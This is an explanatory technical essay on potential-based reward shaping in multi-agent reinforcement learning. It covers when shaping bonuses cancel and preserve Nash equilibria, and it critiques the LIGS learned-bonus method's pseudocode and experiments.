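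In the hunters' game, the equilibrium in which both go to the forest and hunt stag gives the potentials Φ(start) = 3.6, Φ(forest) = 4 and Φ(meadow) = 3. Leading the pair to the forest then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and leading it to the meadow earns 0.9 × 3 − 3.6 = −0.9. In the forest, a hunter gets 4 − 4 = 0 for hunting stag with its partner and 3 − 4 = −1 for deserting to hunt hare. As long as the partner keeps to the equilibrium, every right choice earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward. Without the bonus, leading the pair to the meadow would not reduce the hunter's reward until one step later.

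As Lu and colleagues admit, a designer who knew these values would already have solved the game, so in practice the potential can only be an approximation. A second difficulty arises only with several agents, because a state can have a different value in each equilibrium. If both hunters hunt hare in the forest, the forest is worth 3 to each of them. A designer who sets its potential to 4 is assuming that both will hunt stag. But hunting hare together is still an equilibrium with the bonus, because two hare hunters now get −1 each, and one who switches to stag alone gets −4.

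### Why other bonuses on moves can fail

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, which Devlin and Kudenko did not attempt. If a bonus F(s, s′) depends only on the state an agent leaves and the state it enters, and is not potential-based, then it changes the equilibrium of some game.

They adapt Ng, Harada and Russell's single-agent proof and construct the game from three states. In s₁, player 1 chooses between moving directly to s₃ and moving to s₂, from which the game goes on to s₃ and stays there. The other players' actions have no effect. With no potential left to collect in s₃, a potential-based bonus would pay the same total on both routes. For any other bonus, s₁ and s₂ can be chosen so that the totals differ by some amount

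Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃).

In the constructed game, player 1 receives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct move and zero for anything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the bonus. The bonus adds Δ to the detour relative to the direct route, which makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the bonus switches player 1's preference from the detour to the direct route.

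Let the bonus be 1 for moving from s₁ to s₂ and 0 otherwise. Then Δ = 1, and the direct move gives a reward of 0.5. Without the bonus, the detour gives 0, so player 1 takes the direct route. With the bonus, the detour gives 1, so player 1 takes the detour. The designer could fix this bonus by adding a penalty for leaving s₂. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for s₂ and 0 for the other two states, the bonus for moving into s₂ is still 1. Leaving s₂ then carries a penalty of 1.11, or 1 after discounting, so the detour earns no net bonus.

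The theorem implies only that a bonus without the potential-based form fails to preserve the equilibria of some game, and most such bonuses are harmless in many others. If the reward for the direct move were 2 instead of 0.5, player 1 would take it with or without the bonus of 1 for the detour. If there were no direct route, everyone would have to pass through s₂, and no bonus for doing so could change a decision. A designer who knows the game can therefore choose from more bonuses, as in one-shot games, while potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge. For single agents, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

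The theorem also leaves out bonuses that depend on actions or on the environment's rewards. Doubling each agent's own reward leaves the equilibria unchanged, but giving each agent the other agent's reward as a bonus can change them. Garrido-Merchán uses the prisoner's dilemma to contrast this second kind of bonus with potential-based shaping. With this bonus added to the payoffs from the previous section, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 3 if only one defects. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A designer may well prefer this outcome, but the agents are no longer learning to play the original game.

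Devlin and Kudenko's experiment shows that a state bonus can teach agents the wrong behavior. The first of two agents chooses between a safe route worth 9 and a coordination state, where the two earn 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. In one version, the agents got bonuses of 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for entering the state that follows a mismatch. The agents learned to mismatch, because a mismatch then earned −10 + 10 + 30 = 30 in total, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe route.

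In another version, the designers encouraged the same mistake through state potentials, assigning the highest potential, 15, to the state that follows a mismatch. Those agents never settled on mismatching, because it wasn't an equilibrium with or without the bonus.

### Large populations and hidden rewards

The bonuses also cancel out in mean-field games, which model a population so large that each agent responds only to how the others are distributed over the states. In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the potential depend on this distribution as well as on the agent's own state. Their games last a fixed number of steps without discounting, so the bonuses cancel completely only if the potential is 0 at the end. They credit Devlin and Kudenko with proving that the potential-based form is necessary in Markov games, but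 Lu and colleagues proved this.

In their necessity proof, Chen and colleagues use a population that starts in the centre and splits between left and right. Each agent then loses an amount equal to the share of the population on its side, so in equilibrium half go each way. After adding a penalty of 1 for choosing left, they calculate that a quarter will still go left. That split gives the best average payoff, but it is not an equilibrium. An agent on the left would lose 1.25 and one on the right only 0.75, so agents would keep switching until nobody went left. The example still supports the proof, because the penalty does change the equilibrium, from half going left to none.

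If two sets of rewards have the same equilibria, nobody can tell them apart by watching equilibrium play. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to infer agents' rewards from their behaviour. An observer who sees the hunters walk to the forest and hunt stag can't tell whether they also receive a potential-based bonus.

Observing a single Nash equilibrium reveals even less about the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards consistent with an observed equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Besides differing by a shaping term, these rewards can vary considerably for actions the agents did not take. If two hunters both hunt stag, the observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. Rewards of 2 each when both hunt stag, −1 each when both hunt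 hare and 0 otherwise would fit, although hunting hare together is not an equilibrium under them.

Agents that randomise reveal more about their preferences, because the frequencies of their actions show how much better one action is than another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study a kind of equilibrium in which agents choose better actions more often but not always. (They use "intrinsic" to describe an agent's own preferences, which is nearly the opposite of what it means when applied to designer-supplied bonuses.) Even an observer who knows how much each agent cares about the others can recover the agents' own preferences only up to potential-based shaping.

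Observing the same agents in different groups can determine their preferences up to a constant, if the groups behave differently enough. This result assumes that an agent's preferences depend only on the state and its own action. A shaping term averaged over one partner's behaviour can take that form, but with another partner the same action leads to different states and the term no longer cancels. A designer's bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the state that follows, so it cancels with every partner, and observing the agents in different groups would not reveal it.

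## Conditions the cancellation depends on

A potential-based bonus adds a state's discounted potential to the agent's reward when the agent enters the state, and subtracts the state's potential when the agent leaves. These terms cancel only if every potential that is added is later subtracted, the bonus uses the agent's own discount factor, and the state's potential has the same value when it is subtracted as when it was added.

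### Potentials at the end of an episode

An agent never leaves the state in which an episode ends, so that state's potential is never subtracted, and the total bonus after T steps still includes γᵀΦ(s_T). Because the agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, a non-zero potential in the final state acts as a reward for finishing there.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent that can finish at either of two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With bonuses, moving into the first goal is worth 100 + 10γ and moving into the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second goal, which has no reward, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

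With several agents, the leftover potential can change the equilibria. In the previous section's coordination game, a match earns 10, a mismatch −10 and the safe route 9. Grześ ends the episode right after these rewards and shows that a large enough potential on the mismatch state creates a new equilibrium there. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 30, for example, a mismatch earns −10 + 27 = 17, so neither agent gains by switching to a match. The original equilibria disappear because either agent in a matching pair can get 17 by changing its action, and the first agent does better in the coordination state than on the safe route, whatever its partner does there.

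Setting the final state's potential to 0, while still subtracting the potential of the state the agent leaves, makes the total bonus −Φ(s₀) on every path. Grześ suggested in 2010 giving no bonus on the last move, but the total then still includes the potential of the second-to-last state.

Giving every final state the same potential C is also harmless without discounting, because every path ends with the same extra C. With discounting, the extra term is γᵀC, so a positive C rewards finishing early and a negative C rewards finishing late. *EvIL* (2024), a method for learning from demonstrations, makes its undiscounted bonuses sum to exactly zero by setting the last one to the bonus the agent would get for moving from the final state back to the first.

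Some designers deliberately leave final potentials non-zero. When only reaching the goal is rewarded, zero final potentials give every failed episode the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves final potentials non-zero to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In a game, the same choice can change the Nash equilibria.

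### Episodes cut short by a time limit

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agents are in. Grześ treats the state at the cut-off as final for that episode and sets its potential to 0 for that one visit. Whether this is right depends on whether the task ends at the time limit or would continue if training didn't interrupt it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction, as does *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, which calls the first case "termination" and the second "truncation".

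If the task really ends, the agent has nothing more to earn, and a final potential of 0 is correct. Pardo and colleagues recommend also showing the agent how much time remains, since the best action may depend on it.

If the limit only interrupts training, they recommend adding the learner's estimate of what it could still have earned from the last state. In a game with potential-based bonuses, that value is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so it already includes the repayment. The bonus for the last move should then use the state's usual potential:

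r + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = r + γV(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁).

If a designer sets Φ(s_T) to 0 only in the bonus, the estimate of future value will still subtract the original Φ(s_T), which the bonus never added. The designer should therefore use either a zero potential at the cut-off or an estimate of future value, but not both.

Bonuses that cancel over an episode can still mislead an agent that can't observe how much time has passed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. To offset the penalty, they lowered the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which was 20 in one version. The last move of an episode then earned 20 more than before, whether the agent had reached the goal or run out of time. In some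 runs, the agent got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off. The bonuses still cancelled over each episode, but the agent's value estimates linked the large final bonus to the place instead of the time.

### Mismatched discount factors

Suppose the designer pays γ_FΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but the agent discounts future rewards by a different factor γ. Writing γ_F as γ + (γ_F − γ) separates the part that cancels from the part that doesn't:

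Σₜ γᵗ[γ_FΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ(γ_F − γ)Φ(sₜ₊₁),

where both sums run from t = 0 to T − 1. Even with a final potential of 0, the last sum remains. It amounts to an ordinary reward of (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′) for every state the agent enters.

If γ_F is larger than γ, an agent can gain by delaying the negative bonus that offsets an earlier positive one. For example, let γ_F = 1 and γ = 0.95. An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 receives a bonus of 10. If it leaves 20 steps later for a state with potential 0, it receives a bonus of −10, which is discounted to −3.6, so its net gain is 6.4.

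The leftover can also destroy an equilibrium. In the hunters' game, with γ = 0.9, the forest is worth 3.6 to the first hunter if both hunt stag there, and the meadow is worth 2.7. If γ_F = 1 and the potentials are 10 for the forest and 20 for the meadow, the leftovers are 1 and 2, which raise the values to 4.6 and 4.7. The first hunter then prefers the meadow, so the stag equilibrium disappears. With potentials of 4 and 3, the leftovers would be 0.4 and 0.3, and the hunter would still choose the forest.

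If all potentials lie between 0 and Φmax, the leftovers of two joint policies can differ by at most

|γ_F − γ| · Φmax · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Every original equilibrium is therefore still an approximate equilibrium, with a tolerance ε no greater than this amount. But the amount can be large even when the two discount factors are close. For γ_F = 1, γ = 0.95 and 50 steps, it is 92% of Φmax.

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) used these discount factors in three of its four experiments. The researchers trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, where each agent had to take an item to the right machines and then to the exit within 50 steps. They acknowledge that the mismatch voids the guarantee but consider its practical effect negligible. They cite as evidence the fourth experiment, in which they set both factors to 1 and moved the agents to a state with zero potential at the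 end. That experiment can't isolate the effect of the discount factor because it also introduced an emergency signal that required the agents to freeze.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that Ritz and colleagues left out environment rewards and trained the agents only on changes in potential, such as a gain of 1 for a finished task and a loss of 0.1 for each step. If such bonuses cancel perfectly, every joint policy has a return of −Φ(s₀) and is therefore an equilibrium, including those in which no agent finishes a task. In the first three experiments, the incentive to finish came entirely from the terms that failed to cancel. Some agents in the fourth experiment also learned to finish their tasks, presumably because their value estimates had not yet connected the final canceling term to their earlier actions.

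### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as training reveals more about the task. In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko show that this is safe if the bonus has the form

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The proof is the same cancelling sum as for fixed potentials. The value Φ(s₁, t₁) that the agent receives on reaching s₁ is also the value it repays on leaving, and so on for every later state, which leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀).

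The potentials never have to converge, although earlier work had suggested that an agent could not converge until its potentials did. They must still be 0 at the end of an episode. For games that never end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that they must instead stay within fixed bounds.

The cancellation fails if the designer recomputes a state's potential between the agent's arrival and departure and subtracts the new value. Suppose the forest and the meadow both have a potential of 2 when the hunters arrive, but the designer raises the forest's to 5 before they leave. A hunter in the forest gains 2 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, a net loss of 3, or 2.7 after discounting. Leading the pair to the forest to hunt stag is now worth 3.6 − 2.7 = 0.9, while the meadow is worth 2.7, so the stag equilibrium disappears.

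A program makes this mistake after each update if it computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the latest potentials at every step. It should instead store the potential it used when the agent arrived in a state and subtract that value when the agent leaves.

Many learners also store past moves and train on them repeatedly, so they need a way to handle old bonuses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares the options. Updating only the potential of the state the agent enters breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials from the latest version gives a valid bonus for fixed potentials, but the learner's rewards change with every update. Keeping the original bonuses preserves the cancellation along the original path, but each batch of training data mixes bonuses from different versions. The review raises this issue about *Automating Potential-based Reward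 Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which relies on the 2012 theorem while repeatedly revising its potentials.

If a potential depends on the agent's action, the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) leaves the term −Φ(s₀, a₀), which can depend on the agent's choice of first action. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the potential must be added back to the Q-values during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential that depends on time and action. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the optimal policy.

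Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with random potentials that kept changing. First, they had a single agent find its way through a maze, where it lost 1 per step and gained 100 at the goal. One group of agents received no bonuses. For a second group, the program drew a new potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a state. For a third, it drew the potential between 0 and the agent's distance from the goal, which tended to encourage moving away. In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents in all three groups learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though those with bonuses took longer to learn it.

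Another experiment tested two agents in the coordination game, with the safe route worth only 5. Each agent had its own random potentials. In one version these lay between 0 and 50 in every state, and in another between 35 and 50 after a mismatch and between 0 and 15 elsewhere. In 100 runs of 500 episodes each, agents without bonuses learned to match less than 10% of the time. Both kinds of random bonus made matching more common by changing how the agents explored, and no pair settled on mismatching. The test was demanding because the bonuses were often larger than the environment's rewards, but it used a small game and the correct form of the bonus, so it doesn't show how much harm an incorrect form would do.

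### Potentials the agents cannot see

In a simulation, the designer can base potentials on information hidden from the agents, such as where the deer are. The bonuses still cancel because their sum depends only on the states the game passes through, not on what the agents observe. Chance may determine the hidden starting state, but the agents can't influence it, so the average total bonus is the same for every joint policy, even if the agents remember past observations. The equilibria therefore don't change. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the cancellation to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states.

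This argument assumes that the agents don't use the bonuses as clues while they act. If hunters receive a bonus on reaching the forest only when deer are nearby, they can tell from the bonus whether to hunt stag. If their policies take recent rewards as input, the hunters are playing a game in which they have more information, and that game may have different equilibria.

Hidden potentials also make learning noisier. Suppose the forest's potential is 10 when deer are nearby and 0 when they aren't, each half the time. With γ = 0.9, arriving adds 9 or 0 to the first hunter's bonus for choosing the forest, and leaving later subtracts the same amount, after discounting. Q-learning updates its estimates one step at a time, and the hunter can't tell whether deer are nearby. The average gain of 4.5 on arrival cancels the average discounted loss of 4.5 on departure, but each arrival bonus is 4.5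 above or below its average, which is more than the 3.6 that the stag hunt itself is worth to the hunter at that point.

The estimates can also be wrong on average. Suppose a quiet path always leaves the deer nearby, a noisy path always scares them away, and the hunter takes each path half the time. The hunter receives a bonus of 9 on arriving by the quiet path and none by the noisy one, but the estimate for the forest includes only the average later loss of 4.5. The quiet path therefore appears to gain 4.5 and the noisy path to lose 4.5, although the bonuses cancel on both. A learner that adds up rewards over whole episodes avoids this error because it counts each gain together with the later loss that cancels it. Pardo and colleagues make the same point about agents that can't see how much time remains.

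### Neural networks and finite training

The theorems compare the payoffs of two games but don't imply that learning will reach an equilibrium of either. Independent learners have no general guarantee of this even without bonuses, and neural networks add approximation errors. Ritz and colleagues defend their mismatched discount factors by pointing out that deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with neural networks, have no convergence guarantee. But such learners can still respond to changed incentives, and if the bonuses change the equilibria, even perfect learning may lead to the wrong behaviour.

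Standard training software can also break the cancellation by altering the rewards. Some programs clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In the previous section's example, with γ = 0.9, the detour through the middle state earned bonuses of 2.6 and then −4. Clipping changes these to 1 and −1, for a discounted total of 0.1, while the direct route still earns −1, so the detour is now better by 1.1. Rescaling rewards by a factor that changes during training can cause a similar problem, because the same potential may be added at one scale and subtracted at another.

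Even when the bonuses cancel exactly, the agent has to learn that they do. Early in training, an agent may have learned that entering the middle state earns 2.6 but not that leaving it loses 4. Until its estimates reflect that loss, the bonus works like an ordinary reward. This allows the bonus to guide exploration, but it can also mislead the agent if training stops too soon.

Müller and Kudenko found that adding the same constant to all non-final potentials can determine whether a deep Q-network learns a task. The constant changes the total bonus by the same amount on every path, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does change the reward at each step. When an agent first tries an action, its estimate for that action rises only if the reward, including the bonus, is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. If initial estimates are near zero, the estimate therefore tends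 to rise after a positive reward and fall after a negative one.

They trained networks with γ = 0.99 on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the top. Of the constants they tried adding to the potentials, only 0 and −100 led to reliable solutions, and −100 worked best. Adding −100 raises the reward for each non-final step by 1, which exactly cancels the −1.

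In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, lowering the potentials in the same way kept performance close to zero, probably because the agent receives a large bonus as soon as the pole falls. Lowering the potentials by 100 raises the immediate reward for a fall by 100, but raises the reward for each further upright step by only 1. Keeping the pole up is still better over a whole episode, but the network has to learn the value of many future steps before its estimates reflect this.

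## A designer that learns which bonuses to give

Designers rarely know enough to choose good potentials, because the most helpful ones are the values of an equilibrium that nobody has computed yet. In LIGS (Learnable Intrinsic-Reward Generation Selection), Mguni and colleagues leave this choice to a second learning program, the Generator. It observes the agents as they train and learns by trial and error where to give bonuses and how large to make them.

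Nobody can check such bonuses in advance, because they are close to random early in training and later depend on what the Generator has learned. LIGS therefore restricts their form so that they should cancel over an episode, whatever values the Generator outputs.

The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, develops its theory only for common-payoff games, in which all agents receive the same reward. The theory therefore doesn't cover opponents in a soccer game or hunters who each keep their own catch. But the cancellation doesn't depend on a shared reward, so that part of the argument also applies to other Markov games.

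### What the Generator maximises

The Generator observes the state and the actions of all the agents. It is a reinforcement learner too, with its own objective, which has the form

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + L(sₜ, aₜ) − c·Kₜ ) ].

R is the team's reward from the environment. L is a novelty term, which is larger when the agents do something they have rarely done. Kₜ is 1 if the Generator turns the bonuses on at step t and 0 otherwise, so each activation incurs a penalty of c.

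Random network distillation is a common way to measure novelty. One neural network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to predict its output. The predictions are poor for an unfamiliar input and improve as the input is repeated, so a larger error indicates a newer input.

LIGS puts the novelty term in the Generator's objective, not in the agents' rewards. If the agents received it directly, they might keep looking for new things at the expense of the task. The Generator is rewarded when the agents explore, but it can encourage them only through bonuses that cancel out.

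The Generator's bonuses change only what the agents learn, and so how they act after their next update. The bonuses don't affect the next state or the team's reward. If the agents stopped learning, the Generator's best choice would be to leave the bonuses off, because each activation would incur a penalty of c without changing how the agents act. While the agents are learning, the Generator has to learn from noisy returns whether an earlier bonus improved their later actions.

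### The switch and the bonus

LIGS divides the Generator's task into two decisions. At each step, the Generator decides from the current state whether to flip a switch Iₜ, which is 1 when bonuses are on and 0 when they are off. While they are on, it also chooses a number θₜ. The agents then learn from

R(sₜ, aₜ) + Iₜ (θₜ − θₜ₋₁/γ).

This kind of switch is called "switching control", a term from control theory, where an operator incurs a fixed penalty for each change of operating mode. Without a penalty for activating bonuses, the Generator might as well leave them on everywhere, and would then have to learn a good θ for every state. The penalty gives it an incentive to concentrate on the states where bonuses help most.

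The bonus closely resembles potential-based shaping, with θ as the potential. The agents receive θₜ now and lose θₜ/γ one step later, where dividing by γ offsets the discounting. But a state potential depends only on the state, whereas the Generator can choose different values of θ on two visits to the same state. It can also respond to the agents' actions. For example, if two hunters choose stag together for the first time, the Generator can immediately raise θ to encourage that choice with a positive bonus.

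### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the Generator turns the bonuses on at step j and off at step k, and that θ is 0 at both steps and at every step when the bonuses are off. The bonus at step j is then 0. The discounted bonuses from step j + 1 to step k add up to

γʲ⁺¹(θⱼ₊₁ − θⱼ/γ) + γʲ⁺²(θⱼ₊₂ − θⱼ₊₁/γ) + … + γᵏ(θₖ − θₖ₋₁/γ) = γᵏθₖ − γʲθⱼ.

As with state potentials, only the first and last terms remain. They are the values of θ when the switch flips, and both are 0, so the total is 0. If the Generator turns the bonuses on several times in an episode, the bonuses in each period add up to 0.

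The following example uses γ = 0.9.

| Step | Switch | θ | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | turns on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | on | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | on | 18 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 6.48 |
| 3 | turns off | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −14.58 |

The agents gain 8.1 and 6.48 and then lose 14.58, so the total is zero. It would still be zero with any other numbers in place of 9 and 18.

The sum cancels for every sequence of numbers, however the Generator chooses them. These numbers may depend on the agents' actions, earlier states or chance, and the Generator may change its policy between episodes. LIGS also avoids the term −Φ(s₀, a₀) that other action-dependent potentials leave over, because θ starts at 0 whatever the agents do.

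Every joint policy therefore earns exactly the same return with the bonuses as without them:

Vᵢ′(s₀; π) = Vᵢ(s₀; π).

Potential-based shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s₀) from every return, and here even that constant is missing. The best responses, the Nash equilibria and a team's best joint policy all stay the same. (Mguni and colleagues reach their own conclusions about equilibria by a longer route, which the next section examines.)

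The condition also applies to the end of an episode. If an episode ends after step T while the bonuses are still on, the agents keep γᵀθ_T, just as they would keep a non-zero potential in a final state. Either the Generator or the program has to set θ = 0 for the last step.

Even when the bonuses cancel out, they can make learning harder. At step 3 in the table, the agents lose 20 because θ was 18 one step earlier. If the Generator had chosen 1.8 instead, they would have lost 2 in the same state after the same actions. An agent that estimates values from the state alone can't tell these cases apart, so its estimates become noisier, as they do with potentials that depend on hidden information.

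### The unpaid last bonus

In the table, the −20 that offsets the agents' earlier bonuses comes at the step when the switch turns off. The proof includes that step in its sum. But the agents' reward formula multiplies the bonus by Iₜ, which is already 0 at that step, so the agents never receive the −20 and keep the 14.58 they gained earlier.

There are two simple ways to fix this. The program can charge the last repayment after the switch has turned off, or the Generator can bring θ back to 0 one step earlier, while bonuses are still on. The second fix requires the Generator to know one step in advance that it will turn the bonuses off.

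In the paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, the bonus is instead γθₜ₊₁ − θₜ. This is the next step's bonus multiplied by γ, and it has the same form as potential-based shaping. If the bonuses are on from step j to step k − 1, their discounted sum is again γᵏθₖ − γʲθⱼ, so the change of form is harmless in itself.

The problem is again the last number that the Generator draws before turning the bonuses off. Algorithm 1 draws a new θₜ₊₁ at each step while the bonuses are on and sets θ to 0 only while they are off. The sum therefore starts correctly, with θⱼ = 0, but the last number need not be 0. No later bonus subtracts it, so the agents keep γᵏθₖ. Taken literally, the implementation table makes this worse, because it lists the Generator's choices as the integers from 1 to m, which don't include 0. The program would have to set θ to 0 by a separate rule.

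The agents can influence the leftover, which would otherwise be harmless. The Generator chooses when to turn the bonuses off based on the state, and the agents' actions help determine the state. The leftover therefore acts as an ordinary reward for reaching states where the Generator turns the bonuses off at a high θ.

In the team version of the stag hunt, the first hunter again chooses between the forest, worth 3.6 if both hunt stag there, and the meadow, worth 2.7. The bonuses are on at the start, with θ = 0. Whichever way the pair goes, the Generator draws a 2 for the next step, so both hunters get a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

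In the forest, the Generator keeps the bonuses on for one more step and θ returns to 0. The hunters then give back 2, or 1.8 after discounting, so the forest is still worth 3.6. In the meadow, the Generator turns the bonuses off on arrival, so the hunters give nothing back. The meadow is now worth 2.7 + 1.8 = 4.5, so the team's best joint policy is to go there and hunt hare.

The program must also reuse each number at the next step. If it drew θₜ₊₁ once for the current bonus and again for the next, it would add one number and subtract another. Even if the two were equal on average, their difference would add noise to the agents' rewards.

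### Two discount factors in the tables

The implementation table gives a discount factor of 0.95 inside the bonus, while the hyperparameter table lists 0.99. If the agents discount by 0.99, the bonuses don't cancel, even if θ is 0 whenever the switch flips. By the mismatch formula from the previous section, a reward of (0.95 − 0.99)θₜ₊₁, or −0.04θₜ₊₁, remains at each step.

This is small for one step but adds up. If θ stays at 1 for 50 steps, the agents lose about 1.6 in total after discounting, which would exceed the reward in a task that gives a reward of 1 for success. With θ at 10, they would lose about 16.

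The two errors bias the agents in opposite directions when θ is positive. Omitting the last bonus attracts them to states where the Generator turns the bonuses off. The mismatch makes them avoid states where the Generator keeps the bonuses on, even though it may have turned them on there to encourage exploration. The two effects aren't necessarily equal, so they can't be relied on to cancel out.

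These problems are in the printed description, and the code used for the experiments may not have them. Pseudocode often leaves out bookkeeping, so the code may reset θ whenever the switch flips, and one of the two discount factors may be a misprint. Mguni and colleagues don't appear to have published code for LIGS that would settle this.

The same questions arise about ROSA, a single-agent version of the method from Mguni and colleagues' *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Switching Controls* (2021). ROSA uses the same form of bonus and the same proof, and the paper says it is easy to make θ equal 0 at the switches. But ROSA's algorithm has the same form as that of LIGS, and the paper's tables list the same pair of discount factors.

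Two further details of ROSA make the condition harder to meet. Each period of bonuses ends at random, so the last θ can't be known in advance, and the program would have to deduct the offsetting amount afterwards. ROSA also clips rewards to a fixed range. If it does this after adding the bonuses, the bonuses may no longer cancel.

### Three foraging tasks

The experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Most combine the Generator with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. MAPPO's agents act separately but share a value estimate during training. Mguni and colleagues compared LIGS with MAPPO alone and with several other methods for teams, including LIIR, which also learns bonuses for the agents.

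The first tests used level-based foraging, where agents with different skill levels move around a grid and collect food. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which agents can collect an item only if the combined level of the agents near it is high enough.

Mguni and colleagues built three tasks on this basis. In one, all the agents had to collect the same apple at the same moment, and an agent that tried without the others received a penalty. An agent exploring at random is penalized for the right action far more often than it is rewarded, because the others are rarely in position, so it can easily learn never to try. LIGS learned the task better than the competing methods.

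Another task tested whether the agents would settle for a small, easy reward in one part of the grid when they could get a much larger one by both going to another part. This resembles the stag hunt, with the easy reward as the hare. LIGS reached high rewards quickly, and MAPPO took far longer to match it. If the bonuses cancelled, both methods were learning in games with the same equilibria, and the Generator helped by changing how the agents explored.

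In the remaining task, two teams raced to collect an apple. The opponents followed a fixed policy, and the learning team received a reward only if it got there first. Because its agents shared one reward and the opponents didn't learn, the learners were playing a common-payoff game despite the competition between teams. LIGS did well here too, but the task didn't test bonuses for two sides that are both learning.

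### StarCraft battles and the random switch

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit on a team, and the game's built-in AI controls the opposing army. Mguni and colleagues trained each method on five of the challenge's maps, three times per map with different random seeds. LIGS had higher win rates than the other methods.

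Three runs are few for methods whose results vary a lot between runs. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of a given one would still beat all three of the other 1 time in 20 by chance. A consistent lead on five maps is harder to explain by luck, but its size remains uncertain. More recent work on learned bonuses often uses more runs. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses five, and a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tunes its settings on three seeds and evaluates them on ten others, which also prevents the tuning from favouring lucky runs.

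Mguni and colleagues also tried the Generator with independent PPO learners on a corridor task, and it again improved the results. This test comes closest to the setting of independent learners, because the agents don't share a value estimate. It also suggests that the benefit isn't specific to MAPPO. But this was only one task, and the agents still shared a reward.

In another experiment, Mguni and colleagues replaced the learned switch with one that turned the bonuses on and off at random. The agents then did worse than agents without any bonuses. The researchers take this as evidence that the Generator has to learn where bonuses are useful.

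According to the theory, the random switch should leave the best joint policy unchanged, as long as θ is 0 at every flip. The agents may have done worse because badly timed bonuses made their rewards noisier, and training ended before they had overcome this. But if the program left the last bonus of each period unpaid, a random switch could also have changed the task. A switch set by a fair coin at every step turns off about once every four steps, and the agents would keep a leftover bonus each time. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with a program that records the total bonus for each episode would help, since that total should be 0 apart from rounding errors.

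The main results have the same limitation. The higher win rates in the learning curves show that the Generator helped the agents, but they don't show that the bonuses cancelled, because a bonus that changes the equilibria can also help a team win.

The abstract on the conference's website makes a bolder claim, that LIGS can tackle tasks "previously unsolvable by MARL methods" (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning). The abstract of the revised paper, from March 2022, omits this claim. The experiments support only the milder version, because comparing LIGS with a few methods can't show that no earlier method would have solved a task.

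*Escaping Local Views* (2026) still evaluates its agents on foraging and the original StarCraft battles, but it adds SMACv2, a 2023 version that tests whether agents can generalise. LIGS came out before SMACv2, so its StarCraft results come from the older battles.

### Later learned designers

No one seems to have independently replicated LIGS, and it hasn't become a standard baseline. For example, *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests learned bonuses on foraging and StarCraft, as Mguni and colleagues did, and compares its method with LIIR and four others but not with LIGS.

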